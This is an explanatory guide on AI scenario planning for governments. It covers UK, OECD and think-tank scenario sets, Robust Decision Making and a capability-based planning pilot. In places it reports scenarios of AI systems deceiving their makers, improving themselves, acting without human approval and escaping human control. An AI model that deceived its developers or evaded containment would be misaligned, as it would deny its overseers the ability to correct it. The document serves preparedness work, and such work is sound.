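A planning group that argues over which analogy is correct may settle on a single one, as happened with 1918. It can instead give two teams conflicting analogies and ask each to write a scenario in which its analogy holds.

The government in this example has 18 months to prepare. In month 6 of both scenarios, a developer has a new model that can do in a day what takes a skilled programming team a month.

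| | The Dynamo | Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Electricity | The Manhattan Project |
| What the developer does | Sells access within weeks | Keeps the model secret and uses it for research |
| What follows | Criminals adopt it quickly, and utilities are still testing it in month 18 | By month 12 it has built a much stronger model, and foreign spies are trying to steal it |
| What the government lacks | Engineers who can help utilities use the model to repair their software | Any right to see inside the company, and a way to talk to the rival state |
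| Strategy the analogy suggests | Spread the technology and train people | Restrict it and guard it |
| What goes wrong if the other scenario arrives | The government has trained thousands of people but learns of the stronger model too late | Restrictions keep the model from the utilities that need it, while criminals use a competitor's |

As the last row shows, each strategy looks sensible in its own story and its weakness appears only in the other, which is why it helps to write both. Each team should also answer Alexander's question by naming the evidence that would make it abandon its analogy. The Dynamo team might name a developer that uses its best model internally for six months before selling it. The Los Alamos team might name a free model that matches the secret one.

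The two stories can also happen in sequence. A developer might keep the model secret until month 12, when a thief publishes it and everyone has it at once. The government would then have to switch from guarding the model to helping utilities defend themselves against it, with no time to train the engineers.

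## Building the set of scenarios

A planning group that works from two analogies gets two scenarios, and in the last example both depended on what one developer did with a powerful model. A government's plans also depend on whether progress slows, how many jobs AI replaces and whether other states cooperate. Each extra uncertainty multiplies the number of possible futures, but a busy minister will read about perhaps five. Planners have to discard nearly all the possible futures, and they can easily discard the ones that would have caused the most trouble.

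### From 27 uncertainties to five scenarios

British officials built a set of scenarios in a hurry in 2023, to have material ready for the AI Safety Summit that November. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) explains that they began with 27 factors that were important to the future of AI and hard to predict. Even with two outcomes each, these would combine into about 134 million futures, so the office grouped them into five broad uncertainties and gave each one two extreme outcomes for 2030.

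| Uncertainty | One extreme | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Gradual improvement, with human oversight | Early AGI that sets its own goals and improves itself |
| Access | Large companies control the systems | Start-ups and open-source developers have them too |
| Safety | Safety measures keep pace with AI | Safety measures fall behind |
| Use | People and businesses use AI in many daily tasks | They use it much less |
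| Global cooperation | States share resources and align their rules | States withhold resources and their rules diverge |

Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. The office compared every outcome with every other and eliminated combinations that seemed especially implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting. After the vote, the office restored the detail it had removed. It scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty and described how the world might get there. More than 70 experts contributed at some stage.

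Grouping autonomy, self-improvement and understanding of the physical world under "capability" means that a choice between high and low makes all three rise or fall together. A real capability jump could easily be uneven, with an AI system that outperforms any human hacker but can't reliably load a dishwasher. Planners who group their uncertainties should return to the longer list when they write the scenarios.

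### Ruling out combinations

The office took the checking step from general morphological analysis. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed the approach in the 1940s, and Tom Ritchey later adapted it to policy problems that nobody can put into equations. Planners draw a table with a column for each uncertainty and list its possible values underneath. One value from each column makes a combination. Planners then take two values at a time, rather than whole combinations, and ask whether both could hold in the same world. If not, they delete every combination that contains the pair.

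With five two-way uncertainties, checking pairs of values instead of whole combinations saves no work, since there are 40 pairs and only 32 combinations. It does save work with longer lists. For example, six uncertainties with five values each give 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs.

Ruling out a few pairs of outcomes can remove more than half of the combinations, so the final set can depend heavily on a handful of judgements. When every uncertainty has two values, excluding one pair removes a quarter of the combinations, cutting 32 to 24. Four exclusions, each sharing an outcome with the next, leave exactly 13, though the office may have reached its 13 by another route.

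The Government Office for Science's newer set, from 2026, includes two values that planners might rule out as a pair. At the lowest level of adoption, people use AI mainly for certain tasks and give it little autonomy. At the highest level of labour displacement, AI replaces large numbers of workers and creates few new roles. The office notes that significant displacement would require higher adoption, so the two values are inconsistent. Excluding the pair removes 625 of the 15,625 combinations. But the office adds that uneven adoption could still displace many workers, so planners might keep low adoption with a middling level of displacement. They should record which pairs they excluded and why, so that someone can challenge those choices later.

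Other exclusions are more debatable. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors, dropped those that were mainly causes or effects of others, and turned the remaining nine into yes-or-no questions. The questions are precisely defined. For instance, AI research counts as automated once AI agents can make the whole process at least three times as fast. The nine questions give 512 combinations of answers. The Centre ruled out the 128 that combine an escalating US–China AI race with no automated AI research, because it thought AI would not become such a high national security priority without the rapid gains that automation brings.

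Governments can race because of what they believe about a rival. In the late 1950s, many American politicians feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. This "missile gap" did not exist, but fear of it helped speed up American missile building.

### The British set of 2026

For its 2026 update, the Government Office for Science kept most of the 2023 themes and rewrote the scenarios. It separated AI's effect on jobs from the amount of AI use, which brought the number of uncertainties to six, and scored each from 1 to 5. It also grouped the five scenarios under its three paths of progress.

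| Scenario | Progress | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slowed | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slowed | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continued | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continued | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Taken off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

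These scores come from the scenario texts, and some differ by about a point from those in the office's charts. They are also relative, and a 1 for capability still means AI systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. The set therefore has no scenario in which progress stops.

Planners can use such a table to check how varied a set is. The scores for Slow Burn and Take-Off differ by a total of 17 points out of a possible 24, while those for Transformation Economy and Take-Off differ by only 8. The more serious weakness is that the only scenario with the highest capability, Take-Off, also has the lowest security, the lowest cooperation and the most job losses. If a policy fails in Take-Off, officials can't tell whether the capability jump or one of these other conditions caused the failure.

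The 2023 set was better in this respect because it had two scenarios with a capability score of 5, one with a safety score of 4 and the other with 1. The office merged them because they overlapped. A planning team can partly make up for the merger by adding a jump to the other scenarios, since the office recommends testing plans against unexpected shocks. Slow Burn is a good candidate because the office warns that slower progress could make a later breakthrough more likely to surprise institutions.

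### Scenarios from other organisations

The Centre for Future Generations sorted its surviving combinations into about ten storylines, and 20 experts commented on drafts. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the result as five scenarios with alternative endings, told year by year. A chart places them on two axes, the speed of progress and how few organisations lead it. The set was built from nine questions, and the axes only help readers find their way around it, although the chart resembles the product of a two-axis workshop.

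The alternative endings solve the problem with Take-Off. In The Plateau, progress is slowing when a company called FrontierAI starts a final training run in early 2027, using five times the computing power of any public model. In one ending, the run brings modest gains, investors pull out and people get on with using the AI they have. In the other, it produces a much more reliable agent, and a wave of automated hacking follows within months. Both endings share the same history up to the result of the run, so a planner can attribute most of the difference between them to the jump.

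The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has produced a narrower set of scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes only what AI systems might be able to do, not who controls them or how states react. In its four scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The paper scores each scenario on nine groups of abilities, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation, and adds two variants in which the abilities develop unevenly. In "Forgetful AI", for example, progress continues but AI remains poor at learning from experience. A ministry can start from these descriptions in any policy area, but it has to add its own assumptions about politics, attackers and the economy.

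The OECD team interviewed experts, reviewed research and extended past trends. It concluded that the evidence was too weak to discount any of the four scenarios, including a plateau at roughly the level of October 2025. AI has advanced since then, so anyone using that scenario now should start the plateau from a later date.

| Set | Starting point | How the authors narrowed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
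| Government Office for Science, 2023 | Five two-way uncertainties | Consistency checks and an expert vote | Five scenarios |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 | Six uncertainties on five-point scales | Revision of the 2023 set | Five scenarios on three paths of progress |
| Özcan and colleagues, 2025 | Nine yes-or-no questions | Consistency checks, grouping and expert comments | Five scenarios with alternative endings |
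| Hobbs and colleagues, 2026 | The speed of AI progress | Expert interviews and trends | Four scenarios, each with two variants |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | One detailed forecast | The writers' judgement | One path with two endings |

### A single detailed path

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. Early in 2027, Chinese spies steal a model the company has just built. OpenBrain's AI systems take over more and more of its research, and in the autumn the public learns from a leaked memo that the newest one may be deceiving its makers. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the company slows down to find a safer design and one in which it races on.

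This much detail gives officials specific things to check. A security service can ask whether it would have noticed the theft, and a minister can ask who would have told her about the memo. Readers who disagree can also point to the step they reject, which is hard to do if the scenario is only that progress takes off.

*AI 2027* covers a narrow range of scenarios. Its two endings share the same history until the autumn of 2027, so both depend on very fast progress at one American company. A ministry that tested its plans only against this story would learn nothing about how they would fare in a long slowdown, or in a jump that begins with a model anyone can download. Vivid stories are also easy to remember, and people tend to overestimate the chance of things they can easily picture.

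A detailed path can still help planners build a wider set of scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations got early ideas for its factors from Kokotajlo's 2021 story about the years to 2026. For its own scenarios, it also used estimates from *AI 2027* as a guide to the most computing power a company could have each year.

### Filtering out the jump

A consistency check is meant to remove contradictions, but planners can also use it to exclude surprising outcomes. The first British set of five scenarios left out superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at every task. The Government Office for Science listed it among its "wildcards", events it considered possible but not likely by 2030, and suggested that policymakers use them as shocks. An official who read only the five scenarios would not have read about superintelligence. The 2026 set includes a scenario called Take-Off,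 in which AI systems improve themselves and outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors, including a "discontinuous take-off", in which a developer goes from automating half of its AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. It left this factor out of the final nine because it thought the main effect would be a higher chance of AI systems with the wrong goals. The Centre still wrote a take-off scenario, but it did not use the speed of the take-off to generate the set. Whether a take-off lasts a month or two years matters greatly to a government, because few of its preparations take less than a month.

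The Centre also ruled out any world with no international AI agreement in which one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else and the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. The last two conditions conflict if the leader is American, but both can be true if the leader is Chinese, so the exclusion removes the future in which China pulls a year ahead.

To find scenarios they wrongly discarded, planners can mark each discarded one "contradictory" or "unlikely". If many are marked "unlikely", the planners have made a forecast without admitting it. They can then restore at least one scenario with very large consequences, provided someone can explain step by step how it would happen.

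### Lopsided sets

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government drew up 15 National Planning Scenarios to guide emergency preparations. Twelve concerned terrorism, and the other three were a hurricane, an earthquake and an influenza pandemic. A city that prepared equally for all 15 would have devoted four-fifths of its effort to terrorism, even if it flooded often and was rarely attacked.

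Planners can detect a skewed set of scenarios by counting how often each kind of future appears. In the 2023 British set, four of the five scenarios scored 1 or 2 for global cooperation and none scored above 3. A policy that relied on an international agreement would have done badly in all of them, and officials might have concluded that such agreements don't work without ever testing one in a world where states cooperate. The Government Office for Science had avoided favourable scenarios so that every future would be challenging. In 2026 it added a scenario called Augmented Growth, with a cooperation score of 5, to balance the set.

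The Centre for Future Generations included powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, only where people misuse them on a large scale. It thought misuse was more relevant to policy than harmless use, which it did not consider unlikely, and it wanted to limit the number of scenarios. A ministry considering a ban on such models would therefore read mostly about their harms, although one ending of The Plateau shows the benefits of smaller open models.

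Comparing several published sets is less of a safeguard than it seems, because some of the same people worked on them. Hamish Hobbs, first author of the OECD paper, also contributed to the Centre's study and advised on the British set of 2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland of *AI 2027* were among the Centre's experts. The British and OECD accounts of fast progress describe robots in the same words. Planners should not treat agreement among these sets as independent confirmation. They could ask someone who rejects the shared assumptions to write an extra scenario.

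### Mistaking the middle for a forecast

When scenarios run from slow to fast, readers tend to assume that the authors expect the middle one. The British and OECD sets both encourage this by using "continues" or "continued" to name a path between slower and faster progress. Neither set assigns probabilities, and the Centre for Future Generations doesn't either. Leaving them out avoids false precision, but readers will then make their own guesses about how likely each scenario is.

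The middle path may be slower than the current trend. In the continued-progress scenarios of both the Government Office for Science and Hobbs and colleagues, AI systems can do work by 2030 that takes a person about a month. A month of full-time work is 3.8 doublings beyond the 12-hour software tasks that the Government Office for Science reports for February 2026. If task length doubles every four months, AI would reach month-long tasks in about May 2027, or in about May 2028 at the older rate of seven months. A later date is defensible because the scenarios cover a wider range of work and require much greater reliability. But the meaning of "continued" depends on the trend used, and a reader who takes these scenarios as the forecast may plan for slower progress than the software data imply.

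If a department's plan fits its budget, staffing and timetable to one scenario and leaves the others in an annex, the department has made the mistake of treating that scenario as a forecast. Using an even number of scenarios helps a little, because there is no middle one to settle on. It also helps to assign each scenario to a different team, which has to say what it would do if that scenario happened.

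Departments can narrow a set in the same way when they adapt it. The Government Office for Science reports that the Department of Health and Social Care used three of the five scenarios and took highly capable AI as a given, because it wanted to know how the health system would use such AI. This made the exercise more relevant but removed both scenarios in which progress slows. A plan to train fewer doctors because AI would do much of their work might succeed in all three remaining scenarios but fail in Slow Burn, one of the two that were dropped.

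### Leaving out policy

The British scenarios contain no new policy from the UK government, so officials can test several policies against the same background. The Government Office for Science concedes that it is implausible for the government to do nothing before 2030. In Transformation Economy, for example, unemployment reaches recession levels and British ministers take no action.

Scenarios that assume the government would otherwise do nothing can make a new policy look better than it is. Suppose AI-assisted attacks would cost £100m if the government did nothing, £60m if ministers used their existing emergency powers, and £40m under a new plan. If ministers would have used those powers anyway, the plan saves only £20m, not £60m. Planners can check for this by writing a second version of each scenario in which officials respond as they usually would under current law.

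Özcan and colleagues include government action in their stories. In The Plateau, the United States, the European Union and China ban the open publication of models trained above a certain scale after a wave of hacking. This is more believable than governments doing nothing, but anyone who wants to use the story to test such a ban has to remove it first.

### How to write a jump into a scenario

Planners need to know which ability has risen, how far it is above the trend, who finds out first and how long others take to get it. Without these details, a scenario such as "AI suddenly becomes much more powerful" is too vague to test.

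Published scenarios usually answer some of these questions. Take-Off, from the Government Office for Science, describes in detail who has access. At first, only the US government has the best systems. Its closest intelligence allies get limited access several months later, and the public gets access several months after that. British officials would therefore have to make early decisions about systems they could not examine. But the scenario gives no figure for how far those systems are above the earlier trend.

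The Plateau, by Özcan and colleagues, gives a useful timetable for how an ability spreads. FrontierAI has its breakthrough in mid-2027, and a rival, OmniAI, matches it four months later. OmniAI lets people download its model but withholds the software that turns it into a reliable agent. Outsiders soon build their own, and by December a group has removed the protections against misuse. Officials know about the first breakthrough from the start but dismiss it as an isolated success. A scenario should also record what people believe about the jump, because officials can know about it and still do nothing.

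The electricity regulator, which needs eight months to get its generators, could describe a jump in AI's ability to hack without human help. In month 0, the best AI systems succeed half the time at hacking tasks that take a skilled person 10 hours, and that length doubles every four months. The trend would reach 40 hours in month 8. Instead, a new model reaches 320 hours that month, which is three doublings above the trend, or a year early.

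| Month | What happens |
|---|---|
| 8 | The developer's researchers measure the new ability |
| 9 | The company tells the government, which tells the regulator |
| 12 | A rival company has a similar model |
| 15 | Someone publishes a model with the same ability, and anyone can download it |
| 20 | The old trend would have reached 320 hours |

If the regulator orders its generators as soon as it hears, they arrive in month 17, two months after criminals can download the model.

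The regulator can then change one detail at a time. If the company waits until month 12 to report, the generators arrive in month 20, five months too late. If the company reports in month 9 but the ability takes twice as long to spread, criminals get it in month 22 and the generators arrive five months early. The jump is the same size in all three versions. Its size affects how much damage an attack could do and how many generators the regulator needs, but whether they arrive in time depends on when the company reports and how fast the ability spreads.

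## Testing strategies against the scenarios

The electricity regulator tested one plan, ordering generators as soon as it hears of a jump, against three versions of one scenario. The generators came too late in two of them. Three versions are too few to show how often the plan would fail or what the failures have in common, and the regulator had no other plan to compare it with. In Robust Decision Making, analysts run such tests on a much larger scale. They use a computer model to test several strategies against hundreds or thousands of futures, look for the conditions in which each strategy fails, and then try to repair it.

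Robust Decision Making grew out of a dispute at RAND in the early 1980s about computer models of war. In April 1982, as a British task force set out for the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict how the fighting would go. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight. The sceptics wondered what insight was worth if it came from predictions that nobody trusted. One answer is that a model can show that a plan works only in some futures, even if it can't predict which future will occur. Robust Decision Making rests on that answer, and RAND describes the method's aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

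### Robust Decision Making step by step

Analysts first settle four things with the people who have to decide: what they want, what they could do, what they don't know, and how actions lead to results. The regulator wants its generators no later than the month in which criminals get the new hacking ability. It doesn't know how long the news will take to reach it, so it considers anything from 1 to 6 months after the developer measures the ability. It considers 4 to 18 months for the ability to reach criminals. Delivery takes 8 months, so the whole model fits on one line:

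the generators are late if (months until the news arrives) + 8 > (months until criminals have the ability)

The analysts then test the plan against the futures. In whole months, there are 6 × 15 = 90 combinations, and the generators are late in 45 of them.

Analysts then look for a short description of the futures in which the plan fails, a step called scenario discovery. This reverses the order of a scenario workshop, where people write the scenarios before anyone tests a plan. Analysts judge a description by its coverage, which is the share of all failures it captures, and its density, which is the share of the futures it describes in which the plan fails.

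| Description | Futures that fit | Failures among them | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals have the ability within 8 months | 30 | 30 | 67% | 100% |
| Within 11 months | 48 | 42 | 93% | 88% |
| Within 13 months | 60 | 45 | 100% | 75% |

A broader description covers more of the failures but also more futures where the plan works. The regulator might prefer the description in the middle row, which covers nearly all the failures and few futures where the plan works.

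When there are many uncertainties, analysts use an algorithm for the search. A common one starts with all the futures and repeatedly trims a slice from the edge of one uncertainty's range, so that failures become more common among the futures that remain. In EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software tutorial, the algorithm searches 882 model runs for 89 cases of interest. Every run that fits the resulting description is a case of interest (100% density), but the description captures only 51% of those cases (its coverage) and sets limits on six uncertainties, which few ministers would remember. An example in OSeMOSYS-RDM's *PRIM Analysis*, a guide for energy modellers, captures 85% of the cases of interest with limits on only the gas price and the cost of solar power. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective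 decision support*, tested scenarios of this type in two behavioural experiments and found that users preferred greater accuracy.

Once the analysts know why the plan fails, they can look for alternatives and compare the benefits and drawbacks of each. The regulator's generators arrive late because either news or delivery is slow, and the regulator can try to shorten either delay.

| Strategy | Late in | Drawback |
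|---|---|---|
| Order when the news arrives | 45 of 90 futures | Often too slow |
| The same, with a law that makes companies report within a month | 30 | Companies may not obey |
| The same, with a reservation that cuts delivery to 3 months | 15 | A yearly fee |
| Both the law and the reservation | 0 | Both of the above |
| Order today | 0 | The full price, even if no jump ever comes |

Last, the analysts revise the strategy and look again for futures in which it fails. With both the law and the reservation, the generators are delivered in 4 months, so the revised strategy fails if criminals have the ability within 3 months. None of the 90 futures included that possibility. The regulator has to decide whether it is plausible enough to add, and if it is, the analysts repeat the steps.

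### The Colorado River

In one of the most extensive uses of the method, the US federal government and the seven states that share the Colorado River tested how the river, which supplies nearly 40 million people, would fare up to 2060. Their study, finished in 2012, combined many possible sequences of river flow with six scenarios of demand and two sets of operating assumptions to produce 23,508 futures.

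One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet. Under the existing rules, the lake was vulnerable if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and its flow also averaged below 13 million during an eight-year drought. The historical record already contained such conditions, so the evidence of danger did not depend on climate models.

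The analysts then tested four packages of measures, including desalination, reuse of wastewater and conservation on farms. In the simulations, managers added the next measure on their list only when lake levels or recent flows dropped below set values. In futures with declining supply, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5bn to $7.5bn a year. A package with more environmental measures cost $4.75bn to $5.25bn but protected the lake less well.

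Follow-up work compared flexible strategies of this sort with two fixed ones. Carrying on as before caused high regret in dry futures, and taking every measure regardless of conditions caused high regret in wet ones. The flexible strategies were more balanced, although some still invested too little in the driest futures. The results also showed that if the chance of a severe decline in supply were about 30%, the states would probably need something more drastic than all the listed options, such as water markets or new technology.

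American officials now use related methods to choose the rules for running the Colorado River reservoirs after 2026. In *Appendix F. Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the dams, judges each set of rules by how well it meets the agency's goals across a broad range of flows, and by the flows in which it is likely to fail. The Bureau left out probabilities because scientists do not agree on how to assign them. Its draft environmental impact statement, *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026), concluded that in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts in water use may not stabilise storage. According to RiverWare (2026), whose software the modellers use, they ran each option through 400 possible series of flows for the final version.

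This took a long time even with a trusted model of the river. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026) describes two and a half years of consultation on the range of alternatives, a year longer than the government in the AI example has for everything. Even with the analysis, the seven states still had no deal when the draft came out in January 2026. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* (2026) reports that some experts objected to the futures the agency had tested, because they thought the draft's flow estimates did not allow for future scarcity caused by climate change.

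### Three strategies for AI

Nobody appears to have published a quantified application of Robust Decision Making to AI policy. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) says more broadly that governments have not yet seriously planned for AI across many possible futures. The main obstacle is still that no model links policies to the damage from a capability jump.

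Planners can still work through the comparison by hand, using losses they estimate or invent. Suppose the government with 18 months to prepare can wait, prepare in stages, or prepare fully at once. Preparing in stages could mean drafting laws and reserving equipment now, then doing the rest when signs of a jump appear. The invented losses below are in billions of pounds and include the cost of preparing and the damage from AI. The figures in brackets are regrets, measured against the best strategy in each column.

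| Strategy | Slowed progress | Continued progress | Accelerated progress | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 (0) | 20 (8) | 100 (70) | 100 | 70 |
| Staged preparation | 10 (10) | 12 (0) | 45 (15) | 45 | 15 |
| Full preparation now | 40 (40) | 25 (13) | 30 (0) | 40 | 40 |

Staged preparation has the smallest maximum regret, because its result is within £15bn of the best available in every scenario. Full preparation has the smallest worst-case loss, £40bn compared with £45bn for staged preparation. A government that would go bankrupt if it lost more than £40bn should therefore choose full preparation. For a government that could absorb a £45bn loss, full preparation reduces the worst-case loss by only £5bn, but costs £30bn more than staged preparation if progress slows.

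Planners need to check each action separately. Sarma and colleagues note that plans for harder scenarios often work well in easier ones, and a good emergency contact list does, but full preparation does worst in both of the easier scenarios in this table.

The regret rule's result can depend on which strategies are in the table. Suppose someone adds a fourth plan, closing the country's data centres, with losses of 100, 60 and 0. Nobody using the rule would choose it, since its largest regret is 100. But the smallest loss under accelerated progress is now 0 instead of 30, so the largest regret of staged preparation rises to 45. The largest regret of full preparation stays at 40, so it becomes the choice. A lobby group could therefore change the result by proposing a plan it never expected anyone to adopt. Officials can guard against this by agreeing on a list of realistic options before they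 calculate regrets.

A planner who is willing to use probabilities can ask which strategy has the lowest expected loss. To keep this simple, leave out continued progress and let p be the chance of acceleration:

waiting: 100p

staged preparation: 10(1 − p) + 45p = 10 + 35p

full preparation: 40(1 − p) + 30p = 40 − 10p

If p is the chance of acceleration, waiting and staged preparation have the same expected loss when 65p = 10, or p is about 15%. Staged and full preparation have the same expected loss when 45p = 30, or p is about 67%. Between those two values, staged preparation has the lowest expected loss. An official who puts that chance at 20% and a colleague who puts it at 60% can therefore agree to prepare in stages without settling their dispute.

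All of this assumes that the government gets a warning and completes the later stages in time. If the jump comes without warning, the staged plan's loss under accelerated progress might be 90 instead of 45.

| Strategy | Slowed progress | Continued progress | Accelerated, no warning | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 (0) | 20 (8) | 100 (70) | 100 | 70 |
| Staged preparation | 10 (10) | 12 (0) | 90 (60) | 90 | 60 |
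| Full preparation now | 40 (40) | 25 (13) | 30 (0) | 40 | 40 |

Now full preparation has both the lowest maximum loss and the lowest maximum regret. With only the slowed and accelerated cases, staged preparation never has the lowest expected loss, because it beats waiting only if the chance of acceleration is above 50% and beats full preparation only if that chance is below 33%. Waiting is best up to a chance of about 36%, and full preparation is best above that. Of the two officials who agreed before, one now wants to wait and the other wants to prepare fully.

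Staged preparation can still be the best choice if continued progress is likely, because it does better than the other two strategies in that scenario. With a 60% chance of continued progress, it has the lowest expected loss as long as the chance of acceleration is below 22%.

The government can also ask how large the loss from a late response would have to be before it should abandon staged preparation. Staged preparation does best on regret if its loss under accelerated progress is below 70. In the two-scenario calculation, it has the lowest expected loss for at least some probabilities if that loss is below 82.5. The government therefore only needs to know whether its loss after a surprise would be nearer 45 or 90, which depends mostly on how much it could do in the first few weeks.

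### A pilot of capability-based planning

Officials who cannot estimate losses can still use capability-based planning. They collect a wide range of scenarios, ask what a government would have to be able to do in each, and give priority to the capabilities that would help in many of them. Britain ranked an influenza pandemic as its top risk from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations did not allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread, such as the one that causes COVID-19. A plan that covers several diseases is more likely to include measures that help against the one that arrives.

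Mengesha and colleagues in Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce published a pilot of the method for AI crises in August 2026. They chose four classes of threat and, for each class, three questions with two possible answers. They then looked for a scenario to fit every combination of answers.

| Threat | The three questions |
|---|---|
| Humans lose control of AI | Do few or many actors have the AI capability? Is the harm tangible? Has AI begun to improve itself? |
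| AI concentrates power | Does someone intend the outcome? Do they have the authority to use AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI helps to cause a biological disaster | Does someone intend it? Do they have the authority? Do few or many actors have the AI capability? |
| AI helps to carry out cyberattacks | Does someone intend it? Do few or many actors have the AI capability? Does the AI act without human approval? |

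Three questions with two possible answers each give eight combinations, so four classes could produce 32 scenarios. The paper gives the number as 28 in one place and 29 in another. When several stories fitted the same combination, the team chose the most severe one.

The team described each response capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed AI system, and listed 65 of them. To rate a capability in a scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates. Does the crisis create a need for the capability? Could a competent government improvise it in time? Would the response fail without it because nothing could replace it? The rater then scores the capability's effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.

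A government can apply several decision rules to the same ratings. Suppose a rater considers cutting off a rogue AI system's computing power in a scenario that threatens human survival. The crisis creates a need for the cutoff, and nothing could replace it. The rater scores its effectiveness at 3 and its side effects at 2.

| Rule | What a capability needs to pass | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | The crisis creates a need; effectiveness of 2 or 3; side effects of 1 or 2 | Passes |
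| Decisive only | Effectiveness of 3; side effects of 1 or 2 | Passes |
| Do no harm | Effectiveness of 2 or 3; side effects of 1 | Fails |
| Load-bearing | No substitute; effectiveness of 2 or 3 | Passes |
| Worst case | The same as load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten human survival | Passes |

The team ranked capabilities by the share of scenarios in which they passed. "No-regret" is therefore a weaker standard than the name implies. A capability can rank first without passing in every scenario, and it can pass despite side effects rated significant on the team's scale.

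The two coordination capabilities, getting institutions to act and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under nearly every rule. If that result holds up, a government can start on coordination before deciding how much risk to accept. Mengesha and colleagues recommend two inexpensive steps: naming a lead institution for each type of crisis, and checking which contacts in AI companies and allied governments would take part in a response. Coordination is useful in many crises but rarely enough to end one. When the team counted only capabilities that could decide the outcome, getting institutions to act passed in only 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems rose to 32%, the highest share.

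Loss of control was the hardest threat to prepare for. In some of its scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated had no substitute, so the lack of any one of them could make the whole response fail. If a government has all 12 and each independently has a 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them work is 28% (0.9^12). A government that has built six of the 12 may be no safer than one that has built none, which makes it hard for a minister to show progress from one budget to the next.

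Governments were also less able to improvise a response to this threat. The team estimated the gap between what a crisis required and what a competent government could improvise. The gap was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks, where health agencies and security services already have some of the necessary abilities.

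The evidence for all of these results is weak. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and assigned the ratings itself instead of asking a panel of experts. It calls its collection of ratings "arguably underpowered" and treats the specific ranking as tentative. No state has ever had to contain a rogue AI system, so a rating of whether a government could improvise a way to do it is an informed guess. The finding about the 12 capabilities depends on many such guesses about whether a substitute exists. A full set of ratings would cover 1,820 pairs of capability and scenario, with up to five answers for each, and the team did not have enough working hours to complete one. It tried using language models as raters but says their ratings must first be checked against those of experts.

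The scenarios also lean towards fast progress. When the team compared them with the Government Office for Science's five scenarios for 2030, only 14% fitted Slow Burn, in which AI progress slows. But each would be possible in at least two of the five, and the team argues that this makes the resulting list of capabilities no-regret under the government's own view of the future. That claim is too strong for expensive items, because a government that built a large containment force would have little use for it in Slow Burn. It is more reasonable for items such as a list of contacts, which cost little if the crisis never comes.

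### Do missing probabilities hide a weighting?

Robust Decision Making and the pilot both postpone or skip the question of how likely each future is. Critics object that this only moves the probabilities into the choice of scenarios, where nobody examines them.

The share of futures in which a plan fails depends on which futures are tested, though a busy reader could easily take it as the chance of failure. The regulator's first plan failed in half of its 90 futures, which assumed the ability would take 4 to 18 months to reach criminals. With a range of 4 to 11 months and no change to the model, the same plan would have failed in 42 of 48 futures, or 88%. Because the regulator tested every whole month once, the longer range gave more weight to a slow spread than the shorter one would have.

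Analysts also have to decide whether uncertainties are correlated. Suppose the jump is large in half of the scenarios and comes without warning in half. If the two are independent, a quarter of the scenarios contain a large jump without warning. If the large jumps are exactly the ones that come without warning, half of the scenarios do, and a plan that fails only in those scenarios fails twice as often. *The deep uncertainties of designing scenarios to assess vulnerabilities under deep uncertainty* examines this problem with a model of water rights in the Colorado River basin. It repeats the analysis for more than 100 water users with sets of scenarios based on different assumptions. Most methods try to be neutral by treating uncertainties as independent and every value as equally likely. According to the study, these assumptions can bias which policies look most robust.

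The regret rule doesn't avoid the problem either, although it never adds up scenarios. If planners remove accelerated progress from the loss table as too far-fetched, the largest regret falls to 8 for waiting and 10 for staged preparation, so planners following the rule would wait. Leaving a scenario out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. If planners keep accelerated progress in the table, it determines the result no matter how unlikely it is.

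Mengesha and colleagues accept the objection. They write that without explicit weights, "library composition becomes the implicit weighting", and that another team would have drawn up a different set of scenarios. They still prefer this to adding probabilities, which would require the predictions that the method is meant to avoid. Their main example of what can go wrong with probabilities is Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, which excludes emerging risks more than two years away and any risk with an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. An official who wrongly judged a capability jump to be just below that threshold would remove it from the plans altogether.

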